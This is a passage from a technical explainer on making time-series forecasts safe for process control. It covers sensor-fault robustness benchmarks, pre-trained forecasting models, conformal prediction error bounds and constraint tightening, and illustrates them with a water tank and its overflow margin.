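A severity $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault on a straight line from no effect to the strongest setting. Apart from missing data, which affects everything, a higher severity also means more faulty channels, from one up to half of those that the fault can affect. The test draws $s$ at random, with all values equally likely, for each of 10,000 sampled cases. For a fault $p$, the score is the ratio of the average errors, and the overall score is the worst of the eight:

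$$D_p = \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad D_w = \max_p D_p$$

Taking the maximum over faults keeps seven harmless ones from hiding a disastrous one. Averaging over channels can still hide the effect of a fault in the most important sensor, although this is not a problem for a tank with only one level sensor. In the wind turbine, a fault that affects only some channels hits about a quarter of them on average, so the past power readings stay clean in about three cases out of four. If faults in the other channels did no harm, an average ratio of 1.25 would mean a ratio of about 2 when the power sensor was faulty.

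An extra experiment on the transformer shows that the ratio of fault-time error to clean error depends heavily on the forecasting task. The predictors' worst ratios were between 1.06 and 1.45 when they forecast all seven channels 96 hours ahead, but between 5.6 and 7.5 when they forecast only the oil temperature 6 hours ahead. The ratios are higher for the shorter forecast because its clean error is very small. Its fault-time error is still lower than in the longer task. The tank's forecast also covers a single quantity a short time ahead, so its engineers should expect ratios closer to those for oil temperature.

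### Accurate predictors and robust ones

The benchmark compares five networks trained on each dataset, one pre-trained network, and a rule that repeats either the last value or the previous day's values. Errors are in standardised units.

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest worst-fault ratio | Lowest error under its worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.15 | GRU, 0.352 |
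| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.06 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.06 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Road traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.18 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

The most accurate predictor on clean data also had the lowest error under faults only on the Beijing data. On the road traffic data, missing values raised PatchTST's error by 68 per cent, which put it behind ModernTCN. The ratio alone would also have been a poor guide. GRU, a recurrent network, had the best ratio on the transformer data, but its clean error was 0.664, worse than the 0.634 from repeating the previous day's values.

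The same models led when the researchers repeated the training with two other random seeds, but some leads were small. On the wind turbine, ModernTCN's clean error was 0.004 below that of DLinear, a simple linear model.

The same group's earlier benchmark, *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025), found a sharper conflict between accuracy and robustness. It tested nine kinds of network on six datasets, including measurements from a water treatment plant. DLinear had the lowest test error (0.26) but also the lowest robustness score (0.28). LSTM, another recurrent network, had the highest robustness score (0.64), but its error was nearly twice DLinear's.

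Part of that conflict may come from how the score is calculated. It divides the clean error by the error under each of ten disturbances and multiplies the ten results, so a model that scores 0.95 under every disturbance gets only 0.60 overall. The score also penalises accurate models. If a disturbance adds 0.10 to the error of both networks, DLinear scores 0.72 and LSTM scores 0.83, even though DLinear remains far more accurate. SensorFault-Bench reports the fault-time error next to the ratio, so readers can see this effect.

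### Which remedies help

Windmann and colleagues also tested several ways to make a predictor more robust. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training input that increases the error most, and trains the network on the result. Randomised training adds random noise to the inputs instead. An ensemble combines several models. Reversible normalisation rescales each history by its own mean and spread, and undoes the rescaling in the forecast. Fault augmentation trains on artificial faults. The researchers used seven types that were related to but different from the test faults, such as a drift that grows over time.

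Each cell in the table gives the change in the worst-fault ratio, then the change in error under the worst fault. Both are averages over the networks tested, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136 / −0.038 | −0.059 / −0.026 | 0.000 / −0.005 | +0.023 / −0.016 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 / −0.009 | −0.023 / −0.016 | −0.005 / −0.007 | −0.019 / −0.037 |
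| Reversible normalisation | +0.053 / +0.025 | +0.110 / +0.037 | +0.124 / +0.010 | +0.267 / +0.071 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 / −0.007 | −0.019 / −0.008 | −0.001 / +0.002 | −0.025 / −0.026 |

Adversarial and randomised training worked best on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where noise and other value faults did the most damage. Randomised training's success is not very surprising, because it prepares the network for one of the eight test faults. Ensembles brought smaller gains but reduced the error during faults on all four datasets.

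Reversible normalisation made the fault-time error worse everywhere, although it lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data. An engineer who looked only at clean error would have adopted it. For a constant offset, the reason follows from the method itself. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the history $x$, the forecast is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\, g\!\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu$$

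If the tank's level sensor reads 5 cm low throughout the history, $\mu$ falls by 5 cm and the input to the network $g$ does not change. The forecast therefore falls by exactly 5 cm, and $g$ cannot use the inflow meter to correct the error because the offset never reaches $g$. This shift in the forecast is useful when the level really has changed, which is why developers use the method. This effect does not explain the damage on the traffic data, where missing data was usually the worst fault.

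The averages also hide large differences between networks. On road traffic, fault augmentation lowered PatchTST's ratio by 0.174 but raised the ratios of the other four networks by an average of 0.012, so the apparent benefit for that dataset comes from PatchTST. On the Beijing data, adversarial training lowered DLinear's ratio by 0.335 but GRU's by only 0.018, and it slightly raised GRU's fault-time error. Engineers need to test a remedy on the network they intend to use.

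Choosing training settings on faulty validation data can also make the remedies more effective. The main results use settings chosen on clean data. When the researchers instead chose settings by the worst error during faults, the gain from fault augmentation rose from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on road traffic. However, the validation faults were of the same kinds as the test faults, so the gain could be smaller for unanticipated faults.

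### Pre-trained models in three studies

Time-series foundation models are pre-trained networks that are attractive for a plant with little data. One such model, Chronos-2, did best in the test on local grid feeders but had very different results in three other studies from 2026.

In SensorFault-Bench, the predictor's error without sensor faults was about the same as that of repeating the last value on the Beijing data (0.349 versus 0.353) and slightly higher on the wind turbine data (0.401 versus 0.389). It also had the highest worst-fault ratios on the transformer and traffic data. Stuck sensors nearly doubled its error on the traffic data, from 0.602 to 1.150.

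In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) ranked Chronos-2 first on 54 energy datasets. They divided the root mean squared error by the average size of the signal and took the median over all tests. Chronos-2 with weather and calendar inputs scored 0.472. TiRex-2, another pre-trained model, scored 0.474, a difference that was not statistically significant. XGBoost and random forest, two widely used methods based on decision trees, scored 0.611 and 0.696, even though the researchers had trained them on each dataset.

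Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, found that the models' ranking depends on the quality of the inputs. They forecast load a day ahead for two regional grids and one utility, and added random noise to the future values of inputs such as temperature. The table gives the average percentage error for California, where the inputs also include wind and solar generation. A noise level of 1 corresponds to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each input.

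| Future inputs | Chronos-2 as supplied | Chronos-2 with further training | TimesNet, trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72% | 2.55% | 3.08% |
| Exact | 2.47% | 2.13% | 2.40% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 2.76% | 2.32% | 2.43% |
| Noise level 1 | 3.25% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
| Noise level 5 | 5.65% | 3.75% | 3.72% |

At noise level 1, both versions of Chronos-2 did worse than with no future inputs. An operator with poor weather forecasts might do better to leave them out. But in New England the inputs stayed useful at that level, probably because one of them was the grid operator's demand forecast, to which the researchers added no noise.

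The noise is also easier to handle than real weather errors. It is independent from hour to hour, so a network can partly average it out, whereas a real forecast may be too warm for a whole day. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet may tolerate noise because it works with the dominant cycles in the data, but they did not test that explanation. A persistent error might remove TimesNet's advantage. Replaying archived weather forecasts would be a better test, and adding the same few degrees to every hourly temperature would be a simple substitute.

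The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they gave the model different tasks and information.

| | SensorFault-Bench | FETS | Kaljevic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 96 hours | 672 to 8,000 steps, mostly of 15 minutes | Best of several lengths, from 256 hours up |
| Future weather | None | Real forecasts | Exact or with artificial noise |
| Main rivals | Trained networks and a simple repeat rule | Decision-tree methods and other pre-trained models | Trained networks and other pre-trained models |
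| Faults in the history | Eight types | None added | None added |
| Measure | Mean squared error | Median of a normalised error | Mean absolute and percentage error |

The length of the history probably explains much of this result. Obermeier and colleagues found that errors kept falling until the model had about 2,000 steps of history. SensorFault-Bench allows only 96 steps, which cover four days and so cannot show a weekly pattern. A network trained on the dataset may have learned that pattern from the training records, but a pre-trained model has only the history it is given.

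Weather inputs also affect accuracy. For wind and solar power in the FETS benchmark, Chronos-2 scored 0.347 with weather forecasts but 0.562 from past values alone, which is worse than XGBoost's 0.508. This is consistent with Chronos-2's poor result on the wind turbine in SensorFault-Bench. The FETS comparison does not include a rule that repeats the last value, so it does not show whether such a rule would have won on some of the series.

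The choice of measure also calls for caution in safety decisions, because a median stays the same however bad the worst half of the results become. After further training in the FETS study, Chronos-2 was the best model in 18 per cent of the tests, more than any other, but it also failed often, and its median error rose from 0.472 to 0.599. The study retrained a separate copy of the model for each series, although the developers recommend further training only for collections of about a hundred series or more.

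Pre-trained models are still strong candidates when the history is long and the weather forecasts are good, but ranking first on clean data is not evidence that they tolerate faults.

### Rare conditions and new equipment

Engineers can inject sensor faults into a recording and still score the predictor against what actually happened, because the faults don't change the true future. Extreme weather changes the process itself, so if engineers lower the temperatures in a recording, they no longer know what the load would have been. Windmann and colleagues exclude such changes from their benchmark because scoring them could require a detailed simulator. Without one, engineers have to rely on the extreme events already in their records.

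Splitting the data at random wastes those events as tests. Suppose engineers cut an hourly record into windows with 96 hours of history and 96 hours of future, and put a random fifth of the windows in the test set. Two windows that start an hour apart share 191 of their 192 hours, and 96 per cent of the test windows have at least one such neighbour in the training set. The predictor has therefore already trained on nearly all of every storm in the test set.

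Splitting each record by date keeps the training and test data from overlapping. SensorFault-Bench trains on the first 60 per cent of each record and tests on the last 20 per cent, and the same group's earlier benchmark also left a small gap between the parts. But the last part of a record may contain only mild weather. The FETS benchmark scored forecasts on only about 47 days of each 15-minute series. Obermeier and colleagues checked a few longer series and found that the season made no notable difference, but results from an ordinary winter may not hold in a storm like Elliott.

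Engineers can test rare conditions by holding out whole events:

1. Define the event by a physical condition, such as a temperature below −15 °C, and include the hours in which it builds up and fades. Choosing events by their forecast errors would bias the test.
2. Remove every training window that touches the event. With $L$ steps of history and $H$ steps of future, these windows start up to $L + H - 1$ steps before it.
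3. Leave the event out of all other choices as well, including the scaling of the data and the trip level.
4. Train the predictor, run it through the event, and record the largest error in the dangerous direction and whether the decision would have been right.
5. Repeat this for each event and report the events one by one.

This procedure trains on data from after the event, which a real predictor would not have had. Where equipment or customers change over the years, engineers should train only on data from before the event.

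The number of independent events in a test limits what it can show. If a predictor passes five independent storms without a wrong decision, it could still fail in as many as 45 per cent of storms, at 95 per cent confidence, because a predictor that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance of passing all five. Thousands of hourly forecasts from those storms would lower this figure only slightly, since forecasts in the same storm tend to share the same error.

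To test a predictor for new equipment, engineers should hold out all the data from one unit. With records from ten similar pumps, they can train on nine and test on the tenth, first with no history from it, then with a day's, then with a week's. This shows how long a new pump needs other protection before its forecasts are good enough.

Holding out data is harder with pre-trained models, because engineers do not control what the developers trained them on. Both Obermeier and colleagues and Kaljevic and colleagues checked the published lists of training data and did not find their own datasets. That check is not quite enough for a storm that covered half a continent, because the model could have learned the storm's effect on demand from a neighbouring grid's load data for the same days.

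### Deliberate tampering

An attacker who alters measurements can choose the changes that do the most harm, while random faults rarely do as much. A worst-case test therefore searches for the largest forecast error that any change within a fixed limit can cause. Suppose a forecast is the average of 60 readings. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm typically shift it by about 0.13 cm, but 60 changes of 1 cm in the same direction shift it by 1 cm. The test measures the predictor's sensitivity, not the likelihood of an attack, and the search may miss the worst case. SensorFault-Bench leaves these tests out of its score because each attack depends on the model it targets. Adversarial training can reduce the sensitivity, but the main defences lie outside the predictor. Engineers can authenticate measurements, restrict access to the network that carries them, and compare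 the level with the measured inflow and outflow. They can also fit a separate high-level switch that closes the inlet regardless of the forecast.

### Combined faults, feedback and fault rates

Testing one fault at a time makes causes easy to identify, but the effects of faults can add up. Suppose the tank's level sensor lowers the forecast by 5 cm and a faulty inflow meter lowers it by another 5 cm. Either fault alone leaves 4.3 cm of the margin, but together they exceed it. Eight faults make 28 pairs, even before counting severities, so engineers should begin with faults that share a cause. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor. In their benchmark, only missing data affects more than half of the channels.

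Recorded data also leave out feedback. If a controller holds the tank at 70 cm and the sensor starts to read 5 cm low, the controller adds water until the reading is back at 70 cm and the true level is 75 cm. The forecasts agree with the readings, so the forecast error looks normal while the safety margin shrinks. Only a closed-loop test can show this, because the controller in the recording was reacting to correct readings.

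The benchmark's scores do not reflect how often faults occur, although fault frequency can change which predictor is preferable. On road traffic, missing data raises PatchTST's error from 0.453 to 0.759 and ModernTCN's from 0.575 to 0.728. PatchTST would have the lower average error unless data were missing more than about 80 per cent of the time. On the wind turbine, GRU would have a lower average error than ModernTCN if each spent more than about a quarter of the time under its own worst fault. Few operators would accept sensors that fail so often, so the case for the more robust predictor depends on how much harm an error does during a fault.

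Which predictor is best also depends on the mix of mild and severe faults. When the researchers made mild faults more common in the test, PatchTST replaced ModernTCN as the best predictor of road traffic under faults. Engineers therefore need to know from the plant's records how often real faults occur, how long they last and how large they are before they can choose between two such predictors.

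## Putting a calibrated bound on the forecast error

The tank's safety margin of 9.3 cm assumes that forecast errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Engineers can avoid that assumption by taking the margin directly from recorded errors. Split conformal prediction does this for any predictor and any distribution of errors. It produces a bound such that the probability that the next error exceeds it is at most a chosen value, as long as the next run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

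### From sorted errors to a trip level

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out $n$ independent runs that played no part in training the predictor. For the tank, each run is a ten-minute period with the inlet open, and the periods come from different days.
2. Compute one error score for each run. The tank's score is the level after ten minutes minus the forecast, so large scores come from forecasts that were too low.
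3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the tolerated miss rate $a$ and use the score of rank $r = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$ as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 199 runs, the 95 per cent bound is the 190th score and the 99 per cent bound is the 198th, the second largest. If the three largest scores are 9.4, 10.1 and 13.0 cm, the 99 per cent bound is 10.1 cm and the trip level is 89.9 cm.

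The proof depends on the runs being exchangeable, which means that every order of the $n$ recorded scores and the new one is equally probable. Independent runs from the same conditions meet this requirement. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It lies at or below the $r$-th recorded score exactly when its own rank among all $n+1$ is $r$ or lower, so

$$P(S_{\text{new}} \le S_{(r)}) = \frac{r}{n+1} \ge 1 - a$$

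For the tank, this is 198/200, or 99 per cent. Ties between scores can only raise this figure. The proof does not depend on the predictor's quality, but a poor predictor has larger scores and therefore a wider bound.

The rank $r$ cannot be higher than $n$, so the procedure needs at least $(1-a)/a$ runs, as the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows. That is 19 runs for a miss rate of 5 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999,999 for one in a million. At one run a day, a million runs would take more than 2,700 years. Conformal prediction therefore cannot justify very small probabilities of harm, and a plant that needs them has to get them from other protection, such as a separate high-level switch.

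### A bound for all ten steps

The tank's rule uses only the ten-minute forecast, but a controller that plans a path needs a bound that holds at every step. Ten separate 99 per cent bounds would not be enough, because if their misses fell in different runs, as many as 10 per cent of runs would contain a miss.

Engineers can divide the total miss rate equally, which gives each of the ten steps 0.1 per cent and requires at least 999 runs. Or they can give each run a single score, its largest scaled error:

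$$S = \max_{h=1,\dots,10} \frac{y_{k+h} - \hat{y}_{k+h}}{s_h}$$

Here $s_h$ is the typical size of the error at step $h$. If $C$ is the 99 per cent bound on this score, the error stays below $C s_h$ at all ten steps with 99 per cent probability. Each run gives only one score, so 99 runs are enough to set $C$.

Without the scales, the large errors at the tenth minute would dominate the score, and the bound for the first minute would be as wide as the bound for the tenth. The scales have to come from separate data. If engineers tuned them to the calibration runs, those runs would tend to have smaller scores than a new run, and the new run's score would no longer be equally likely to take each rank.

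How much narrower the region becomes depends on how the errors at different steps are related. The table gives the bound at the tenth minute, assuming many runs and Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 4 cm at that step.

| Errors at the ten steps | Miss rate divided equally | Largest scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| One cause shifts all steps together | 12.4 cm | 9.3 cm |
| A new independent error adds to the total each minute | 12.4 cm | 11.6 cm |
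| Unrelated to each other | 12.4 cm | 12.4 cm |

When one cause shifts all ten steps, their misses fall in the same runs, so dividing the miss rate among the steps counts each of those runs ten times and makes the bound wider than necessary. Using the largest scaled error across the steps avoids this. When the errors are unrelated, that method still needs fewer calibration runs, but its bound is no narrower. With the minimum number of runs, either method sets the bound at the largest recorded score, so one unusual run can move it by several centimetres.

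*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches at a 95 per cent target. In a simulation of pedestrians with 20 forecast steps, using the largest scaled error gave 95.6 per cent coverage, and dividing the miss rate among the steps gave 99.5 per cent. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3 and 99.3 per cent. Dividing the miss rate gave the extra coverage by making the regions larger than the target requires. Using the largest scaled error made them much smaller for the pedestrians and somewhat smaller for the aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian errors had more extreme values, which would make the regions especially large when the miss rate per step is very small.

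The scales were chosen by optimisation, using only 50 of the 646 pedestrian trajectories set aside for calibration. In the F-16 test, using more runs to choose the scales narrowed the regions slightly, but coverage then varied more between trials because fewer runs remained to set the bound.

### What the 99 per cent refers to

The stated coverage is an average over new runs and over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A plant has only one calibration set, so its true coverage may be higher or lower than the stated figure. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage for a given number of calibration runs. With 199 runs and a 99 per cent target, there is a 9 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above 2 per cent.

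An engineer who wants more confidence can use the largest of 299 scores as the bound. The true miss rate is then at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because the probability that all 299 scores lie below the true 99 per cent point is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5 per cent.

The coverage is also an average over situations. Suppose storms make up 5 per cent of the tank's runs. The forecasts are right on average in calm weather but average 9 cm too low in storms, and the spread is 4 cm in both. A single bound of 8.1 cm then gives 95 per cent coverage overall.

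| Weather | Runs in 1,000 | Coverage of the 8.1 cm bound | Misses | Bound that would cover 95% of these runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 950 | 98% | About 20 | 6.6 cm |
| Storm | 50 | 41% | About 30 | 15.6 cm |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | About 50 | 8.1 cm |

The bound meets its target overall even though it fails in most storms, when the tank is most likely to overflow. The same problem can affect the trip level, because many calibration runs may come from days when the tank was half empty. If the predictor is less accurate at high levels, the risk of a miss there is greater than the stated rate. Engineers should therefore also calibrate using only runs where the forecast was high.

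Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. The exact combination of level, inflow and weather has probably never occurred before, so there are no earlier scores for it. Coverage can be guaranteed within a few broad groups if the software knows the group when it makes the forecast. A 99 per cent bound for storms then needs at least 99 storm runs, which few plants have.

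Engineers can also let the bound's width vary with the situation by using the spread of an ensemble's forecasts, which often differ more in unfamiliar conditions. They divide each recorded error by the spread and apply the conformal procedure to the result. The spread alone does not bound the error, because models trained on the same mild winters can all make the same wrong forecast.

A predictor that outputs quantiles gives a different width for each situation, but nothing guarantees that the level stays below its predicted 99 per cent quantile 99 per cent of the time. The survey also describes conformalised quantile regression, which corrects this. For the tank, the score would be the actual level minus the predicted 99 per cent quantile. If the bound on that score is 1.2 cm, the software adds 1.2 cm to every predicted quantile. Both methods usually follow changing conditions better than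 a fixed margin does, but the guarantee still holds only on average, so coverage in storms will be poor if the predictor does not detect them.

### Why one long recording is not many runs

The proof fails if the 199 runs come from taking a forecast every minute for a little over three hours. Two ten-minute forecasts made a minute apart share nine of the ten minutes they cover, and all 199 come from the same weather and the same state of the sensor. Their errors therefore resemble one another far more than they resemble the error on another day, so the new score is not equally likely to take any rank.

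In the extreme case, all 199 scores are equal and provide only as much evidence as one run. The bound equals their shared value, and the score of a run from another day exceeds it half the time, although the engineer would be claiming 99 per cent coverage.

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by treating each whole trajectory as one run, with trajectories drawn independently. For the tank, an engineer could take one random ten-minute period from each of 199 days, or fewer if several days belong to the same storm. To cover every forecast made during a day, the score has to be that day's largest error, and each day still counts as one run.

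### Updating the bound during operation

Conditions can change after the calibration runs for reasons outside the system. If storms became more frequent and made up 20 per cent of the tank's runs, the coverage of the 8.1 cm bound would fall from 95 to 86 per cent, even if the errors in each kind of weather stayed the same. Separate bounds for calm and stormy weather would keep their coverage because they do not depend on how common storms are, but engineers can't set a separate bound for a change that nobody has foreseen.

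Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $a$ with a working value $a_t$, which the software uses to choose the rank. The update rule is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(a - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $a_t$ and widens the next region, while each outcome inside the region narrows the next one slightly. If $a_t$ falls below zero, the region becomes infinitely wide, so no further miss is possible until $a_t$ has risen again. If it rises above 1, the region is empty and every outcome is a miss. The value of $a_t$ therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives

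$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - a\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This holds for any sequence of data, with no assumption about exchangeability or the size of the shift. In tests with a 90 per cent target, on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, coverage stayed close to the target, while a fixed method's coverage fell well below it. For the stocks, however, Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days, so the results are only weak evidence of reliability on any particular day.

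With $a = a_1 = 0.01$ and their step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is $199/T$, so after 1,000 forecasts the bound allows the average miss rate to be almost 20 percentage points from its target. But most of that allowance is for regions that are too wide. Since $a_t$ cannot fall below $-\gamma$, there are at most $aT + (a_1 + \gamma)/\gamma$ misses, which is 13 in 1,000 forecasts. The rule stays within this limit by making the region infinite for 97 forecasts after three misses in a row. The tank's inlet would have to stay closed during that time, and nobody can score a forecast that assumes an open inlet while it is closed, so the updates would stop.

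An accident can still happen even if misses are limited to 13. The tank is already overflowing by the time the software can score the first of the seven low forecasts that lead to the overflow. Adaptation could help if earlier forecasts had also been too low, but not if the inflow changed within the last few minutes. Cleaveland and colleagues consider long-run guarantees like this insufficient for applications such as self-driving cars.

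Quiet periods are also dangerous because they shrink the margin. Each outcome without a miss raises $a_t$ by 0.00005. After 1,000 such outcomes, which take less than 17 hours at one forecast a minute, $a_t$ is 0.06 and the margin under the Gaussian assumption has shrunk from 9.3 to 6.2 cm. If a storm arrives then, the tank has only two thirds of its intended margin.

The effect is partly unavoidable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that methods which hold the long-run miss rate very close to its target must give up accuracy in the coverage at each moment, even when conditions are stable. With a perfect 99 per cent bound, the number of misses in 10,000 forecasts would typically differ from 100 by about 10 by chance. A method that allows only much smaller differences has to keep widening and narrowing the region to correct for chance. The paper also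 shows that this loss of accuracy disappears, as far as the rate of growth is concerned, if the permitted error in the average miss rate shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. It constructs a method that uses ordinary split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the count of misses is about to leave its permitted range.

A safety function can cap $a_t$ at $a$, so that the region can become wider than designed but never narrower. The limit on the number of misses still holds, because its derivation requires only that $a_t$ stay above $-\gamma$. The cap removes only the guarantee that the region will not be too wide on average. Preventing $a_t$ from falling below zero would be a mistake, because the infinite region used when $a_t$ is negative limits the misses. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the adaptive rule in the safety analysis of a learned dynamics model, likewise states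 the guarantee only for an $a_t$ with neither restriction.

Later methods react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also corrects the older errors that determine the region, while keeping the same update rule and long-run guarantee. Neither method can use an outcome before it happens, so the ten-minute delay remains.

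### Enlarging the bound in advance

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the region before the system goes into service, so its guarantee covers the next run, but the engineer has to assume a limit on the size of the shift. One measure of size is the total variation distance $\varepsilon$, the largest change that the shift makes to the probability of any event. The probability of a miss therefore rises by at most $\varepsilon$. To keep the miss rate at $a$, the engineer calibrates for $a - \varepsilon$.

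Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. Their score was how far the predictor overestimated the aircraft's smallest clearance above that height. They calibrated on 2,000 runs, then increased the standard deviation of the random variation in height from 3 to 3.5 feet. For an 80 per cent target, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.142 raises the bound from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,885th. In 50 repetitions, only the raised bound reached the target.

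A target of 80 per cent leaves plenty of room for a shift, but a safety function usually has much less. For a tolerated miss rate of 1 per cent, the tank would need:

| Assumed shift $\varepsilon$ | Miss rate to calibrate for | Minimum number of runs | Margin if errors are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 | 9.3 cm |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 199 | 10.3 cm |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 999 | 12.4 cm |
| 1% or more | None left | No number is enough | Infinite |

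Increasing storms from 5 to 20 per cent of runs shifts the distribution by about 11 per cent in total variation, so even a 95 per cent target would require an infinite bound. The bound is infinite because total variation limits how much probability can move but not how far, so the whole 11 per cent could move to errors of any size.

A physical limit on how much each error can change is often more useful. If the level sensor can drift by at most 2 cm between inspections, and the forecast moves no more than the reading does, no error can grow by more than 2 cm, so adding 2 cm to the bound covers the worst case. The limit comes from the sensor's specification and inspection schedule, which other engineers can check.

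Most shifts have no such specification. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a shift is often not known exactly beforehand, and they treat it as a setting that makes the result more cautious. This is still better than ordinary calibration, which implicitly assumes no shift. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed size, which data from before an unprecedented storm cannot confirm.

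Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use an observable quantity to reduce the shift that the bound must cover. In their simulation, a car must pass two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The software measures the obstacles' sideways speed, and a generative model produces artificial error scores for that speed. The planner calibrates on these scores and enlarges the region to allow for the difference between artificial and real scores.

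The tests covered ten environments with different obstacle speeds and destinations, at a coverage target of 90 per cent. Both versions with enlarged regions met the target in every environment and almost always avoided collisions. When the car followed its initial plan without correction, fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations, and artificial scores without enlargement led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor.

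Rahaman and colleagues state that the size of the remaining shift is impossible to know without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions or, failing that, from the most similar conditions on record. They held five environments out of the generative model's training, but these alternated with the five they used, so the test mostly covered conditions between familiar ones. Speed could also be a problem, because each planning step took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial scores, while the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second. The researchers leave for future work the shifts that arise when obstacles respond to the car's plan.

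## Building the error bound into the controller

A bound on the forecast error reduces risk only if the controller keeps its forecasts at least that far from the limit. If the tank's ten-minute forecast can be up to 9 cm too low, the controller has to keep the forecast level at or below 91 cm so that the actual level doesn't exceed 100 cm. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

### Tightened limits

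Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, so each future limit needs its own bound. If $\hat{y}_{k+i}$ is the level forecast for $i$ minutes ahead and $b_i$ is the error bound for that step, every plan has to satisfy

$$\hat{y}_{k+i} + b_i \le 100, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10$$

If the bound grows by 0.9 cm a minute, the planned level must stay below 99.1 cm one minute ahead and below 91 cm ten minutes ahead. For a car, the same rule adds $b_i$ to the distance the planned path must keep from another road user's predicted position.

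If all ten bounds hold together with 99 per cent probability, the water stays below the rim throughout the plan with at least that probability. But the controller makes 1,440 plans a day, so a 1 per cent miss rate would allow a bound to fail in about 14 of them. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, avoid this problem by taking the largest error in each recorded run, separately for each number of steps ahead, as that run's score. Safety then depends mainly on the bound for the next step, because the controller carries out only the first command of each plan. This argument holds only if the controller finds an acceptable plan every time.

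The limit for each moment loosens as the moment approaches. A level planned for ten minutes ahead has to stay below 91 cm, but a minute later that moment is nine minutes away and its limit is 91.9 cm. The old plan therefore still works if the forecast for that moment has risen by no more than 0.9 cm. If it has risen by more, the controller may have no acceptable plan.

### When no plan satisfies the limits

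Suppose the tank is at 93 cm and rising by 1 cm a minute, and the inlet runs at full flow until it shuts. Even if the controller commands it to close immediately, the level will be 97 cm after four minutes, above the tightened limit of 96.4 cm at that point, so the optimiser finds no plan that meets the limit. The tank will probably not overflow if the controller closes the inlet now. But if the software repeats its last command when the search fails, the inlet will stay open and the water will reach the rim in seven minutes.

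A common remedy is to let the plan exceed each tightened limit by a slack $\delta_i$ and to add a penalty $\rho\,\delta_i^2$ to the objective. The optimiser then always returns a command, and with a high penalty that command is to close the inlet. However, if each extra centimetre of level lowers the rest of the objective by $g$, the optimal plan under a squared penalty uses $\delta = g/(2\rho)$ of slack even when it could have used none. A linear penalty on $\delta$ with a slope greater than $g$ avoids this.

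Engineers can also require every plan to end in a state that the controller can maintain, such as a closed inlet and a level below 91 cm. The search for a plan then fails less often, but a sudden change in the forecast can still make it fail, so engineers have to decide in advance how the controller will respond.

### A barrier function with an error margin

A control barrier function is a safety score $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the state $x$ is safe. Instead of checking a list of future limits, the controller allows the score to shrink only at a limited rate:

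$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

For the tank, the score can be the distance to the rim, $h = 100 - y$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the level may rise by at most a fifth of the remaining distance in one minute, which is 4 cm at a level of 80 cm and 1 cm at 95 cm. A score that starts positive therefore never becomes negative. In practice, a filter checks each command against this condition and changes it only as much as needed to meet it.

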